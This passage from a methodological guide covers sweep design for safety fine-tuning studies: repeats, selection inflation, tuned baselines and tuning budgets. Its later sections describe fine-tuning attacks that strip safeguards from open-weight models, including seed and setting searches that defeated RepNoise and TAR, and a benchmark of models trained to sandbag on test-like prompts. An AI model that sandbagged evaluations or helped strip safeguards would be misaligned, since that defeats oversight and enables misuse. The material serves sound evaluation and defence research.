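*Replication or exploration?* (Binois, Huang and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for deciding whether each new run should repeat an old setting or try a new one. The method fits a Gaussian process to the results, estimates how the noise varies across the range, and picks the run that most reduces the average squared prediction error. In one illustration with five existing points, the best sixth run was a repeat under one pattern of noise and a new point under another. Repeats are more useful where noise is high, and wrongly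 assuming constant noise can worsen predictions. Finding where the noise is high also requires some repeats.

### Single runs with a few repeats

A compromise is to run most settings once and repeat a few of them. Plant breeders do the same in partially replicated trials. *Unveiling the interactions between design optimization, modeling strategies, and spatial analysis* tested a version in which most varieties grew in one plot per location and the repeated ones made up 20% of each block.

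With 20 runs, a researcher could try 14 learning rates, each 1.7 times the last, and give three of them two extra runs each. If the noise is similar at all three rates, the extra runs would place σ between 0.64 and 2.20 times its estimated value. One repeated rate should be near the bottom of the range, one where compliance is changing and one just below the cliff, because noise is most likely to differ between those regions.

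In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (September 2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples between supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good answers, and a later stage of reinforcement learning or preference training. In most experiments the later stage was DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested five splits, from all DPO to all fine-tuning, across several budgets, tasks and model sizes. With hundreds of runs or more to complete, they used a single seed, 42, for the whole main sweep.

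Their main finding was that the exact split mattered little. For most tasks, between 55% and 75% of the possible range of splits came within 10% of the best score. They then repeated the mathematics and summarisation experiments on Llama models with three seeds, varying both the choice and order of examples, and the general pattern held. Testing nine splits instead of five on the same two tasks gave similar results.

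These checks support the claim for the tasks they cover. With fewer than 5,000 examples, though, the scores were noisy and the ranking of the splits kept changing, especially for instruction-following on Llama and mathematics on Qwen 2.5. Repeats would have been most informative there, but the three-seed check included neither. The main sweep also used only one learning rate for each stage. Its fine-tuning rate, 10⁻⁵ with LoRA, was far below the best rates in the LoRA sweeps described earlier. Doubling the rates on one task left the trends intact, but a factor of two covers only a small part of the plausible range. If training at such low rates barely changed the models, the splits would look more alike than they are.

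Single runs suit a claim about a broad region of good settings, because the region depends on many scores and one lucky run can't create it. Such a run can easily decide which setting ranks first, though. Wang and colleagues found that the single best split transferred less reliably from small models to large ones than the broad region did.

### How much the best result overstates the truth

If a sweep runs many settings once each and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. Selection inflation is the amount by which it exceeds the setting's true average over repeated runs.

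The calculation is simplest when all the settings are equally good, because the winner is then the luckiest run. With two settings, the higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. Luck averages zero, so the expected inflation is half the expected gap. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) standard deviations. Half the expected gap is therefore ½ × √2 × √(2/π) × σ, or about 0.56σ.

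For n settings, the chance that every run's luck is below x standard deviations is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that one normal draw is below x. The expected value of the largest draw is

∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the normal density and the integral covers all values of x. The last column uses 3.9 percentage points for σ, the higher of the two estimates from Fraser's compliance scores.

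| Equally good settings | Selection inflation | With σ at 3.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16σ | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 6.0 points |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 7.3 points |
| 40 | 2.16σ | 8.4 points |

If 20 learning rates all have a true compliance rate of 10%, the most harmful run will show about 17% on average and the safest about 3%. A researcher could wrongly report either figure as the effect of its learning rate. When the settings do differ, the highest result is inflated less, because the top run need not have had the largest random error. The table therefore gives the worst case, but a sweep with a flat curve comes close to it.

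Repeats reduce the inflation in the winner's score because they leave fewer settings to choose from and make each setting's average less noisy. In the three 20-run plans, the inflation is 1.87σ with one run per setting, 1.09σ with two and 0.46σ with five. This reduction is the best argument for repeats if the researcher intends to report the winner's score directly.

### Confirmation runs

The alternative is to keep the wide search and then retest the winning setting with confirmation runs, which train new models with fresh seeds. These runs weren't used to choose the setting, so their average is an unbiased estimate of its true score. In the example with 10% compliance everywhere, four confirmation runs would average 10% in expectation, with a standard error of about 2 points.

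Including the winning search run in that average brings back some of the inflation. If that run is inflated by 7.3 points, averaging it with four fresh runs gives a result that is too high by 7.3/5, or about 1.5 points. Testing the winning model on new questions doesn't solve the problem either, because the model keeps whatever luck it had in training. Retraining with the winning seed mostly reproduces that luck.

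Results are also inflated again if the researcher uses the fresh runs to pick a winner. Suppose three leading settings get four fresh runs each, and the researcher reports only the highest of the three averages. The largest of three draws is expected to be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and each average has a standard error of σ/2, so the expected result is too high by up to 0.42σ. Reporting all three averages avoids this.

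Choosing a setting by one measure and reporting another reduces the risk of selection bias but doesn't eliminate it. If you choose the learning rate with the highest task accuracy, its accuracy score is inflated, but its compliance score is biased only if the seeds that raise accuracy also tend to raise or lower compliance. Rerunning the chosen setting with fresh seeds removes the bias in either case.

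### Giving more repeats to close contenders

Before confirming a winner, a researcher may want more evidence about which setting it is. An equal number of repeats everywhere wastes runs on settings that are clearly out of contention. Optimal computing budget allocation, a method from simulation research, assigns them unequally. Let σᵢ be the noise at setting i and δᵢ the distance between its true score and the best one. Among the settings that are not best, the numbers of runs follow

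nᵢ / nⱼ = (σᵢ/δᵢ)² / (σⱼ/δⱼ)²,

and the best setting, b, gets

n_b = σ_b × √(Σ nᵢ²/σᵢ²),

where the sum covers all the other settings. A setting half as far from the best gets four times as many runs, and so does one with twice the noise.

Say a researcher wants to find the most harmful of three learning rates. Their true compliance rates are 30%, 26% and 22%, with 4 points of noise at each.

| Rate | Compliance (%) | Distance from the highest | Relative number of runs | Out of 20 runs |
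|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | – | √(1² + 0.25²) = 1.03 | 9 |
| B | 26 | 4 | (4/4)² = 1 | 9 |
| C | 22 | 8 | (4/8)² = 0.25 | 2 |

This split leads to the wrong learning rate about 2% of the time, compared with 3% for an even split. The advantage is small with three settings and grows when a sweep has many poor ones.

In practice, the researcher doesn't know the distances or the noise and has to estimate them from a first round of runs. The rule is also optimal only for very large budgets. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation*, searched for the best way to split various budgets among three options with true scores of 1, 2 and 3, where lower is better and the noise is 6. With 500 runs, the best split was about 44%, 40% and 17%, from the best option to the worst, which is fairly close to the rule. With 20 runs, it was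 10%, 35% and 55%, so the best option got the fewest runs.

This reversal happens because luck decides most of the outcome when noise is six times the gap. With only two runs, the best option's average varies widely and often comes out lowest. With eleven runs, the worst option's average is unlikely to come out lowest by chance. This split is barely better than an even one, since both pick correctly about 52% of the time, and using it would require already knowing which option is best. The large-budget rule, which assigns nine, nine and two runs, picks correctly only 47% of the time. When a first round of runs can't separate the leading settings, splitting the remaining runs evenly among them is safer than following the rule.

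Like adaptive search, the method is designed for picking a winner and leaves much of the curve poorly measured.

### Two plans for 20 runs

The purpose of the experiment should determine how many runs go to new settings and how many to repeats. Here are two plans for one dataset and one step count, with the original model as the baseline.

| Stage | Effect claim | Null claim |
|---|---|---|
| Search, one run per rate | 7 rates | 12 rates |
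| First group of fresh runs | 10 at the most accurate rate | 4 at the highest usable rate |
| Second group of fresh runs | 3 at the next rate down | 4 at the rate with the largest rise |

In the effect plan, the researcher first searches seven learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², each 3.16 times the last, and picks the one with the best task accuracy, as an ordinary user might. If σ is 3.9, ten fresh runs at that rate give an average compliance score with a standard error of 1.2 points. That is enough to detect a rise of about 3.5 points over the original model with 80% power, or closer to 4 points with a t-test. Three fresh runs at the next lower rate show whether a large effect also appears there. The researcher can then claim an effect at the two rates that received fresh runs and use the search runs to roughly estimate the effect at the other rates.

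The same plan works if a researcher instead picks the learning rate with the highest compliance. The fresh runs still give an unbiased estimate for that rate, but the claim is then about the most harmful rate in the search, which users may rarely choose.

The null plan has to cover every rate up to the highest usable one, so it uses more runs for the search. It tries twelve rates over the same range, spaced a factor of 1.87 apart. If the model behaves like Gemma with LoRA, the top three will produce gibberish, leaving nine usable rates and limiting the claim to rates up to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The plan then uses four fresh runs at the highest usable rate, where damage is often most likely, and four at whichever other usable rate showed the largest rise in compliance.

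The researcher also has to state the margin before training, because anyone who has seen the results can choose a margin just wide enough to fit them. Suppose the margin is 5 points, and σ is 1.5 points because the models still refuse nearly everything. The average rise over four runs then has a standard error of 0.75 points, so it must be below 5 − 1.645 × 0.75, or about 3.8 points, for the researcher to say with 95% confidence that the true rise is within the margin.

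The remaining rates have only one run each, which is enough to screen for a rise. If one of them has a true rise of 5 points and the others have none, it will show the largest rise about 95% of the time and so be given the fresh runs. Those runs will fail to detect the rise only 5% of the time. The sweep could still miss a narrow spike between two neighbouring rates.

The repeats also test the assumed σ of 1.5 points. If σ is actually 3.9 points, the smallest margin the same 20 runs can support is about 13 points, which is too wide to be reassuring for a model that started at 2% compliance.

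## Dividing runs among the conditions being compared

Researchers often compare two methods by training both at the same setting. If method A's model complies with fewer harmful requests than method B's, they conclude that A is safer. That conclusion requires the setting to suit both methods about equally well. A shared setting can be unfair if the two methods have different best learning rates, as LoRA and its variants often do. The comparison may also be unfair if the researchers tuned A but left B at a default.

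Suppose A and B each comply with 5% of harmful requests at their own best learning rates, which are 2 × 10⁻⁴ for A and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for B. If B's compliance rises to 20% at 2 × 10⁻⁴, an experiment run only at that rate gives A a 15-point advantage that tuning B's learning rate would eliminate.

### How much a tuned baseline changes the result

Kim and colleagues provide the best measurement of this problem. They started from Qi and colleagues' recipe, full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ with a small batch, and tried other values on Dolly.

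| Value | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁸, 2 × 10⁻⁷, 5 × 10⁻⁷, 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 16, 64, 256 | 16, 32 |
| Gradient accumulation | 1, 5, 10, 20 | 1, 5, 10, 20 |

Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches before each update, so it works much like a larger batch. With batches of 16, one pass over Dolly takes about 900 updates. Accumulating over 20 batches reduces that to about 45.

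Kim and colleagues tested whether gentler training made the models safer only by teaching them less. The team ran the gentler training for more epochs and scored the models on MT-Bench, which grades instruction-following from 1 to 10. On Dolly, the tuned model scored 4.89 and the default 4.46, so the extra safety did not come from learning less. On Alpaca, the tuned model scored slightly lower than the default, 4.67 against 4.98.

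They also tested two defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One mixes safety examples into the training data. The other, their own proposal, keeps a running average of the weights that stays closer to the original model. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (refuses) to 5 (fully complies).

| Training | Dolly: unsafe (%) | Dolly: judge | Alpaca: unsafe (%) | Alpaca: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default values | 15.96 | 1.594 | 18.46 | 1.634 |
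| Safety examples added | 4.81 | 1.421 | 9.81 | 1.552 |
| Tuned values, no defence | 4.62 | 1.338 | 8.08 | 1.340 |
| Running average of weights | 2.70 | 1.024 | 3.08 | 1.052 |

On Dolly, adding safety examples seems to reduce harm by 11 points compared with the default, but it does slightly worse than the tuned baseline, by one response out of 520. The running average beats the default by 13.3 points, but tuning alone achieves 11.3 of those. If the default had been the only baseline, both defences would have seemed to cause an improvement that users can get without any defence.

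The running average's remaining lead on Dolly is 1.9 points, or ten responses, and Kim and colleagues report no repeats with other seeds. Detecting a difference this small would take about 65 seeds per method if the standard deviation between seeds is 3.9 points, or 10 if it is 1.5. Kim and colleagues also seem to have picked the best values using the same prompts they report results on, so the 4.62% may be too low.

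The benefit of tuning varies between models and tests. On Dolly, tuning reduced unsafe responses from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around refusals, it reduced Llama's unsafe responses only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Llama became slightly worse on a test of toxic text.

### What the keyword check counts

The fall from 16% to about 5% comes from keyword matching. A response counts as safe if it contains any phrase from a fixed list, which includes "I cannot fulfill", "illegal" and "As an". A response therefore passes if it warns that something is illegal and then explains how to do it, or if its instructions include "As an alternative".

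The check can also misclassify a genuine refusal. In one of the paper's examples of a successful defence, someone asks for a guide to spreading fake news and the model responds by explaining the damage fake news does. The check would label this response unsafe because it contains none of the listed phrases.

This kind of error could make gentle training look better than it is. Llama-2 usually refuses in stock phrases, and a model that has moved further from its original weights may still refuse, but in different words. GPT-4o's scores provide a partial check. On Dolly, tuning lowered the average score from 1.594 to 1.338, which removes 43% of the excess over 1, the best possible score. The keyword rate fell by 71%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but GPT-4o's scores support the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

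### Equal tuning budgets

A comparison is fairer when each condition gets the same number of search runs, the same rule for choosing a setting, and the same number of fresh confirmation runs at the chosen setting. Unequal searches can make identical methods look different, because selection inflation grows with the number of settings tried. If all settings are equally good and the standard deviation is 3.9 points, a defence tuned over 20 settings would look 2.8 points safer than the same defence tuned over five. Confirmation runs remove this bias, but the method with the larger search may still have found a better setting.

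Results from unequal tuning budgets can still be informative when the method with the smaller budget wins, because giving it more tuning would not change the conclusion (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019, *Show Your Work*). If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both. Testing a tuned defence against an untuned baseline has this problem. Readers often can't tell how much tuning each method received. Of 50 papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled from a 2018 conference on language processing, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% gave the number of search runs and 8% the ranges searched.

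Their reasoning assumes that the search selects settings by the same score that the comparison reports. But in safety work, users usually tune for task accuracy, and more tuning may lead them to a less safe setting.

### The expected best of n runs

No single tuning budget suits every reader, so Dodge and colleagues recommend plotting the expected best result for each budget. The calculation uses runs that a random search has already produced. If V is the score of one random run, the expected best score from n runs is

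Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ],

where the sum covers every distinct score v, and the probabilities are the shares of observed runs at or below v and strictly below v. The best of n runs is at most v only if all n are at most v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n are below v leaves the probability that the best is exactly v.

In this invented example, five runs of defence A refuse 80%, 82%, 84%, 85% and 86% of harmful requests, and five runs of defence B refuse 50%, 60%, 70%, 85% and 95%. For n = 2, the weights from the lowest score to the highest are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36.

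| Search runs (n) | Expected best for A (%) | Expected best for B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4 | 72.0 |
| 2 | 84.6 | 81.2 |
| 3 | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| 5 | 85.6 | 90.5 |

A is the better choice for someone who can do only one or two runs, and B is better with three or more. Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they trained logistic regression and a neural network to classify film reviews, running 50 trials of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten trials, and the network did better with more.

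The table applies to users who choose the setting with the most refusals. If they choose by accuracy instead, the researcher should sort the runs by accuracy and use the same weights to average their compliance scores. Suppose five runs, from least to most accurate, comply with 2%, 3%, 5%, 12% and 25% of harmful requests. Expected compliance is 9.4% for a user who makes one run, 13.8% for one who picks the more accurate of two, and 20.2% for one who picks the most accurate of five. The ranking of two defences could therefore reverse as users tune more.

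With few runs, these curves are imprecise. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula underestimates the expected best on average, because it can count the same run more than once. Their alternative averages over all sets of n different runs, which raises the last row of the defence table to 86% and 95%. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that the alternative varies more from sample to sample and more often picked the wrong winner in their test. They still recommend the original formula for these reasons.

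The choice of formula matters less than the number of runs. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 search runs for the same pair of text classifiers, and the samples disagreed about whether one classifier ever overtook the other. They also show how to calculate confidence bands for the whole curve, which would show this uncertainty. A search of 20 runs per defence can suggest that the ranking depends on the budget, but it can't reliably locate the budget at which the ranking changes.

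### Whether tuning cost belongs to the method

Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, argue that optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, should get credit for being easy to tune. Most users can't search until they find the best setting, so their results depend both on how good that setting is and on how easily a short search finds something close to it. An optimizer that performs very well in a narrow range of settings may serve them worse than one that performs less well at its best but does so over a wider range. The paper therefore defines an optimizer as an update rule together with the distribution from which users should draw its settings.

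In tests on nine tasks, tuning only Adam's learning rate was the most reliable choice at every budget. On classification tasks, also tuning Adam's other hyperparameters gave worse average results for budgets of up to about 16 runs. With large budgets, tuning them all came within 2 to 3% of tuning the learning rate alone.

The argument also applies well to defences that ordinary customers will use. If SafeInstr and BEA work only within a narrow range of learning rates, as *AsFT* reported, they may do well when an expert tunes them and badly when a customer does. The difficulty of finding a safe setting is then a weakness of the defence. It matters less when the question is how well a defence can perform at its best, for example if a company will choose the setting for all its customers.

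One objection is that equal numbers of runs don't mean equal compute. In the film-review experiment, a logistic regression run took 1.56 seconds and a neural network run took 39, so the network took 25 times as long for the same number of trials. If a defence doubles the compute per step, 20 ordinary runs use as much compute as ten defended ones. Teja S and colleagues counted trials but found that their conclusions also held when they counted time. A safety study can make the same check by plotting its results against both trials and time.

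A harder objection is that one condition may have a better-chosen range than another even when both get the same number of runs. If researchers search one power of ten around A's best rate but three powers of ten for B, A gets three times as many runs per power of ten. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that years of experience have narrowed the ranges for familiar methods, and that there may be no simple way to make such comparisons fair.

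Teja S and colleagues dealt with this by first searching widely on every task, then keeping the settings whose results were within 20% of the best and fitting each optimizer's distribution to them. But the final scores don't count the compute used for this preparation. A simpler approach for learning rates is to use ranges of equal width on the logarithmic scale, extend any range whose best rate is at the edge, and report the extra runs.

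### Three ways to spend 60 runs

Suppose a researcher wants to compare ordinary LoRA fine-tuning with two defences and has enough compute for 60 runs of equal length, or 20 per condition. The learning rates go from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², and the standard deviation between seeds is 3.9 points. As with Gemma, rates of 2 × 10⁻³ and above produce gibberish. The last column gives the true difference in compliance between two conditions that a comparison would detect 80% of the time.

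| Runs for each condition | What the researcher compares | Standard error (points) | Detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rates, one run each | Average over the 15 usable rates | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 4 rates, five seeds each | Scores at one rate | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 6 coarse and 2 finer rates, then 12 confirmation runs | Scores at each condition's chosen rate | 1.6 | 4.5 |

With a t-test, the 6.9 rises to about 8 and the 4.5 to 4.7.

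The 20-rate plan supports a claim that one condition is safer on average across the usable range. It can also reveal a reversal, such as a defence that helps at low rates but does harm at high ones. It compares tuned methods poorly, because each chosen rate has only one run. The difference between two such runs has a standard error of 5.5 points, so the true difference must be about 15 points to be detectable.

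The four-rate plan supports claims about named rates, such as "at 10⁻⁴, the first defence is safer than ordinary fine-tuning". One of its rates, 10⁻², would probably produce only gibberish and waste 15 runs. The plan is also poor for tuning because its rates are a factor of ten apart. Three usable rates and three pairs of conditions make nine comparisons. If these were independent and there were no real differences, there would be a 37% chance of at least one looking significant. The researcher should therefore name the main comparison in advance or use a stricter threshold.

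The third plan is the best for claiming that one tuned method is safer than another. Its coarse rates are a factor of four apart, and the two finer rates reduce that spacing to a factor of two around the best coarse rate. The researcher chooses each condition's rate by task accuracy, as a user might, then trains 12 new models at that rate. The conclusion applies to methods that each had eight search runs. It doesn't show which defence is safer at other rates, although the coarse runs could reveal a large reversal.

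The 12 confirmation runs also don't show how much the choice of rate would vary between searches. Another search of eight runs might lead to a neighbouring rate where compliance is quite different. Repeating all three searches would take 24 more runs. A precaution that takes no extra runs is to move four of each condition's 12 runs to its second-best rate, but this raises the smallest detectable difference at the chosen rate from 4.5 to 5.5 points.

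All three plans could easily detect the 11.3-point effect of tuning in Kim's experiment, but none could reliably detect the 1.9-point difference between the tuned baseline and the running average. Reusing seeds across conditions may help if the conditions' results are correlated.

### Sharing one rate or dropping a condition

Using one learning rate for every condition is reasonable when the claim is about that rate. For example, if a fine-tuning service fixes the rate for its customers, a comparison at that rate shows what they will get. Sharing a rate can also work when the conditions use the same training method on similar amounts of data, because their best rates are likely to be close. It is much riskier when a defence changes the loss or the size of the updates.

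A small test of the shared rate is to train each condition once at a third of that rate and once at three times that rate. With three conditions, this takes six extra runs, a tenth of the 60-run budget. If no condition's accuracy improves by more than about two standard errors of the difference between runs, the shared rate is probably good enough. For runs as noisy as LoRA's on Gemma, that threshold is about 2.2 points. In the study by Alderete and colleagues, using the conventional rate lowered LoRA's accuracy by 3.4 points, so a test like this would probably have detected the problem.

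The six models also need safety scores, because compliance can differ sharply between learning rates that give similar accuracy. If which condition is safer depends on the learning rate, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the researcher should tune each condition separately or limit the claim to the shared rate.

Dropping a condition can improve a comparison more than redistributing the runs. With two conditions instead of three, each gets 30 runs. After the same eight-run search, 22 remain for confirmation, and the detectable difference falls from 4.5 points to 3.3. This is worthwhile if the expected difference is three or four points and the third condition is only a variant of a defence already in the study. It also makes sense to drop a defence that stops the model from learning its task at every learning rate in the search. The tuned baseline has to stay, because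 without it the experiment can't show whether a defence provides any benefit beyond that of good training values.

### Acceptance Cards

*Acceptance Cards* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for claims that a fine-tuning defence works. The current version dates from May 2026, and the lead author's page for the paper lists it as under review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

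The proposal covers a narrow type of failure, in which fine-tuning teaches a model to behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, for example by sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The "installed gap" is the model's accuracy on ordinary-looking prompts minus its accuracy on test-like ones. A defence must pass four checks against an undefended baseline to be fully accepted.

| Check | What it requires |
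|---|---|
| Reliability | The 95% interval for the change in the gap is entirely below zero |
| Fresh questions | The gap shrinks by more than two standard errors on questions from new subjects |
| Mechanism | The change in the weights fits the way the defence is supposed to work |
| Transfer | The defence shrinks the gap by a similar amount on a second task |

None of the 46 entries in Konrad and colleagues' audit passed all four checks. This is limited evidence against the entries, because some are baselines, only 14 had results for the reliability check, and only SafeLoRA had results for all four. Konrad and colleagues record missing evidence separately from failure.

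The fresh-question check looks especially useful. The optimizer variant AC-AdamW reduced the gap by 15.6 points on the original 48 questions but by only 5.2 on 300 new ones, below the required 7.4. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary-looking prompts by 11.9 points. The reliability check is also good because it treats different wordings of a question as related. Counting them as independent would have made the error bars about half as wide.

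SafeLoRA reduced the gap by 2.7 points on the main task and by 30 points on the second. It failed the transfer check because the two reductions were too different, even though the defence worked much better on the second task. Requiring only a reliable reduction on both tasks would make more sense for a safety claim.

For comparing methods, the main weakness is that the four checks don't cover how the baseline was tuned. The main audit used one recipe, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for 1,550 steps, and the baseline counts as "matched" because it uses the same recipe. A defence could therefore pass all four checks by beating a baseline trained at a poorly suited learning rate. The error bars cover variation between questions but not between training seeds. Konrad and colleagues ran some defences with three seeds but judged each run separately.

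The card already has a space for the training recipe. It could also have spaces for the range and number of settings the researchers tried for each condition, the rule they used to choose among them, and the results of fresh runs at the chosen settings. Konrad and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning run on their 2-billion-parameter model takes about 30 minutes on a single GPU, so a search over eight learning rates for the baseline would take about four hours.

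## Testing whether a safeguard withstands fine-tuning

Researchers who compare defences mostly want the average result over seeds, because each person who adopts a defence will train with a different seed. But an attacker who wants to remove a safeguard can train several times and keep only the model that answers dangerous questions. A claim that a safeguard resists fine-tuning therefore depends on the worst result within the limits the claim sets, and the seed becomes another variable to search over.

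Suppose one seed in five produces a model that complies with 90% of harmful requests, and the other four produce models that comply with 5%. The average compliance rate is 22%, which could be mistaken for the result of a partly effective safeguard. But an attacker who makes ten runs with different seeds has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one model that complies with 90% of harmful requests.

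In an ordinary sweep, the highest score suffers from selection inflation because part of it is training luck that other people won't share. An attacker can keep the lucky model, so that luck counts as part of the result when testing whether a safeguard resists fine-tuning. Only luck in the test itself, such as random variation in the model's answers, makes the score misleading. To check a successful attack, researchers therefore need to ask the same saved model new questions, not train new models with fresh seeds.

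### Two safeguards from 2024

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) presented RepNoise, a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. RepNoise trains a model until its internal activations on harmful text resemble random noise. The researchers then fine-tuned the protected model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵, 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, an unprotected Llama-2-7B-Chat scored between 0.47 and 0.74 after these attacks, and the protected one scored between 0.08 and 0.13.

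The three learning rates differ by less than a factor of three, so even a perfect result would cover only a narrow range of rates. Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that higher rates, more data or a thorough search of training settings could defeat RepNoise, and said it was not yet a comprehensive defence.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested TAR, a method that simulates 64-step fine-tuning attacks during safety training and adjusts the model to make them fail. They used it mainly to suppress weapons-related knowledge, which they measured with multiple-choice questions where guessing scores 25%. The first version of the paper reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, after tests with up to 28 different attacks. On the biosecurity questions, the protected model averaged 31.3% after the attacks, compared with 70.5%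 for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

An average over 28 attacks can hide a safeguard's complete failure against a few of them. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% accuracy and two bring it back to 70%, the average is 28.2%, barely above guessing. TAR's results had a similar pattern, as only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, and LoRA largely broke the safeguard.

### Five shuffles of the same attack

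Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested both safeguards in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the published models, code and training settings, but ran each attack five times, each time with the training examples in a different random order.

The original RepNoise code kept the examples in a fixed order and always chose the model's most likely word, so each published score came from a single run with no randomness. With the examples shuffled, the most harmful of the five runs at each of two learning rates, 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, scored almost the same as the unprotected model.

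For TAR, they repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The original paper had reported that two failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, all three reached more than 60% with at least one order of the data. The originally reported scores for both safeguards were within the range of the five new scores, so they were plausible results of single runs but poor guides to the worst case.

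The attack code also affected the results. RepNoise's original code trained the attacked model partly on the prompts and on padding, the filler added to make examples equally long. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used training program, attacks on both safeguards succeeded more consistently. A weak or faulty attack can therefore make a safeguard look strong, and running the attack with more seeds won't correct that.

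They also found that small changes to the training settings could defeat TAR, and that fine-tuning on data without the restricted content could restore much of the behaviour each safeguard was meant to remove. A claim that a safeguard resists fine-tuning therefore needs to state which data it covers, as well as which learning rates and step counts.

### The sampler that ignored the seed

Tamirisa and colleagues found a fault in how their software shuffled data. When training ran on several processors, the Hugging Face data sampler replaced the user's seed with a default one. As a result, the model had already been trained against the data orders later used to test the safeguard.

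After fixing this, they confirmed that the outcome at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the data. In five repeats of one attack, the safeguard held consistently for about 500 steps before the results began to diverge. Their revised tests use 500 steps by default and run each of the 26 biosecurity attacks with three seeds. After these shorter attacks, models protected by TAR now average 35.2% accuracy on the biosecurity questions, compared with 61.3% for the best of the other methods tested, so TAR still has a clear advantage.

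The rise from 31.3% to 35.2% can't be attributed to the sampler alone, because the researchers had also retrained the safeguard after finding restricted material in supposedly harmless data, and had changed the set of attacks. The new figure is still an average over attacks and seeds. If two seeds leave accuracy at 25% and a third raises it to 65%, for example, the average is 38%. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result over several seeds, because a defender can't control which seed an attacker uses.

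The revised step count is close to what outside testers have found for other safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that defence papers often claim resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, while independent tests have found that the best methods withstand several hundred. It also notes that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At that price, an attacker can afford to try many seeds.

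### A search for each model

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched over attack settings rather than using a fixed list. It tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. Eight of its nine attacks fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless text. The ninth changes the model's internal inputs and ran at a single setting because each run took seven to eight times as much compute.

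Each pair of model and fine-tuning attack got 40 adaptive trials, for a total of 21 × 8 × 40 = 6,720 runs. A full grid over the same choices would require many more runs.

| Choice | Range searched | Values in a full grid |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | 7 |
| Maximum steps | 16 to 1,024 | 6 |
| Schedule | Constant or cosine | 2 |
| Prompt format | Three formats | 3 |
| LoRA rank | 8 to 64 | 4 |

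With seven learning rates, each 3.16 times the last, the full grid for a LoRA attack has 7 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 1,008 runs, so 40 trials cover about 4% of it. The three attacks without a LoRA rank would need 252 runs each. Running the grid for all eight attacks on all 21 models would take 121,716 runs, about 18 times as many as the search used, even with only one seed per setting.

Hossain and colleagues scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. From each set of trials, they kept the most harmful model that had lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were vulnerable too, with smaller searches on models with 32 and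 70 billion weights finding scores between 0.86 and 0.93.

A score of 0.74 doesn't always mean that fine-tuning did a lot of damage, because some models already scored high before any attack. Mistral-7B-Instruct started at 0.64. The scores also depend on the judge. Using a second automated judge lowered the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct across the malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.76.

The capability limit makes sense because a broken model is of little use to an attacker, but the search maximised harmfulness alone and applied the limit only afterwards. For Qwen3-8B, the most harmful full fine-tuning run cut the MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, so the limit excluded it. Trials near such settings use up part of the 40-trial budget but provide little information about usable attacks.

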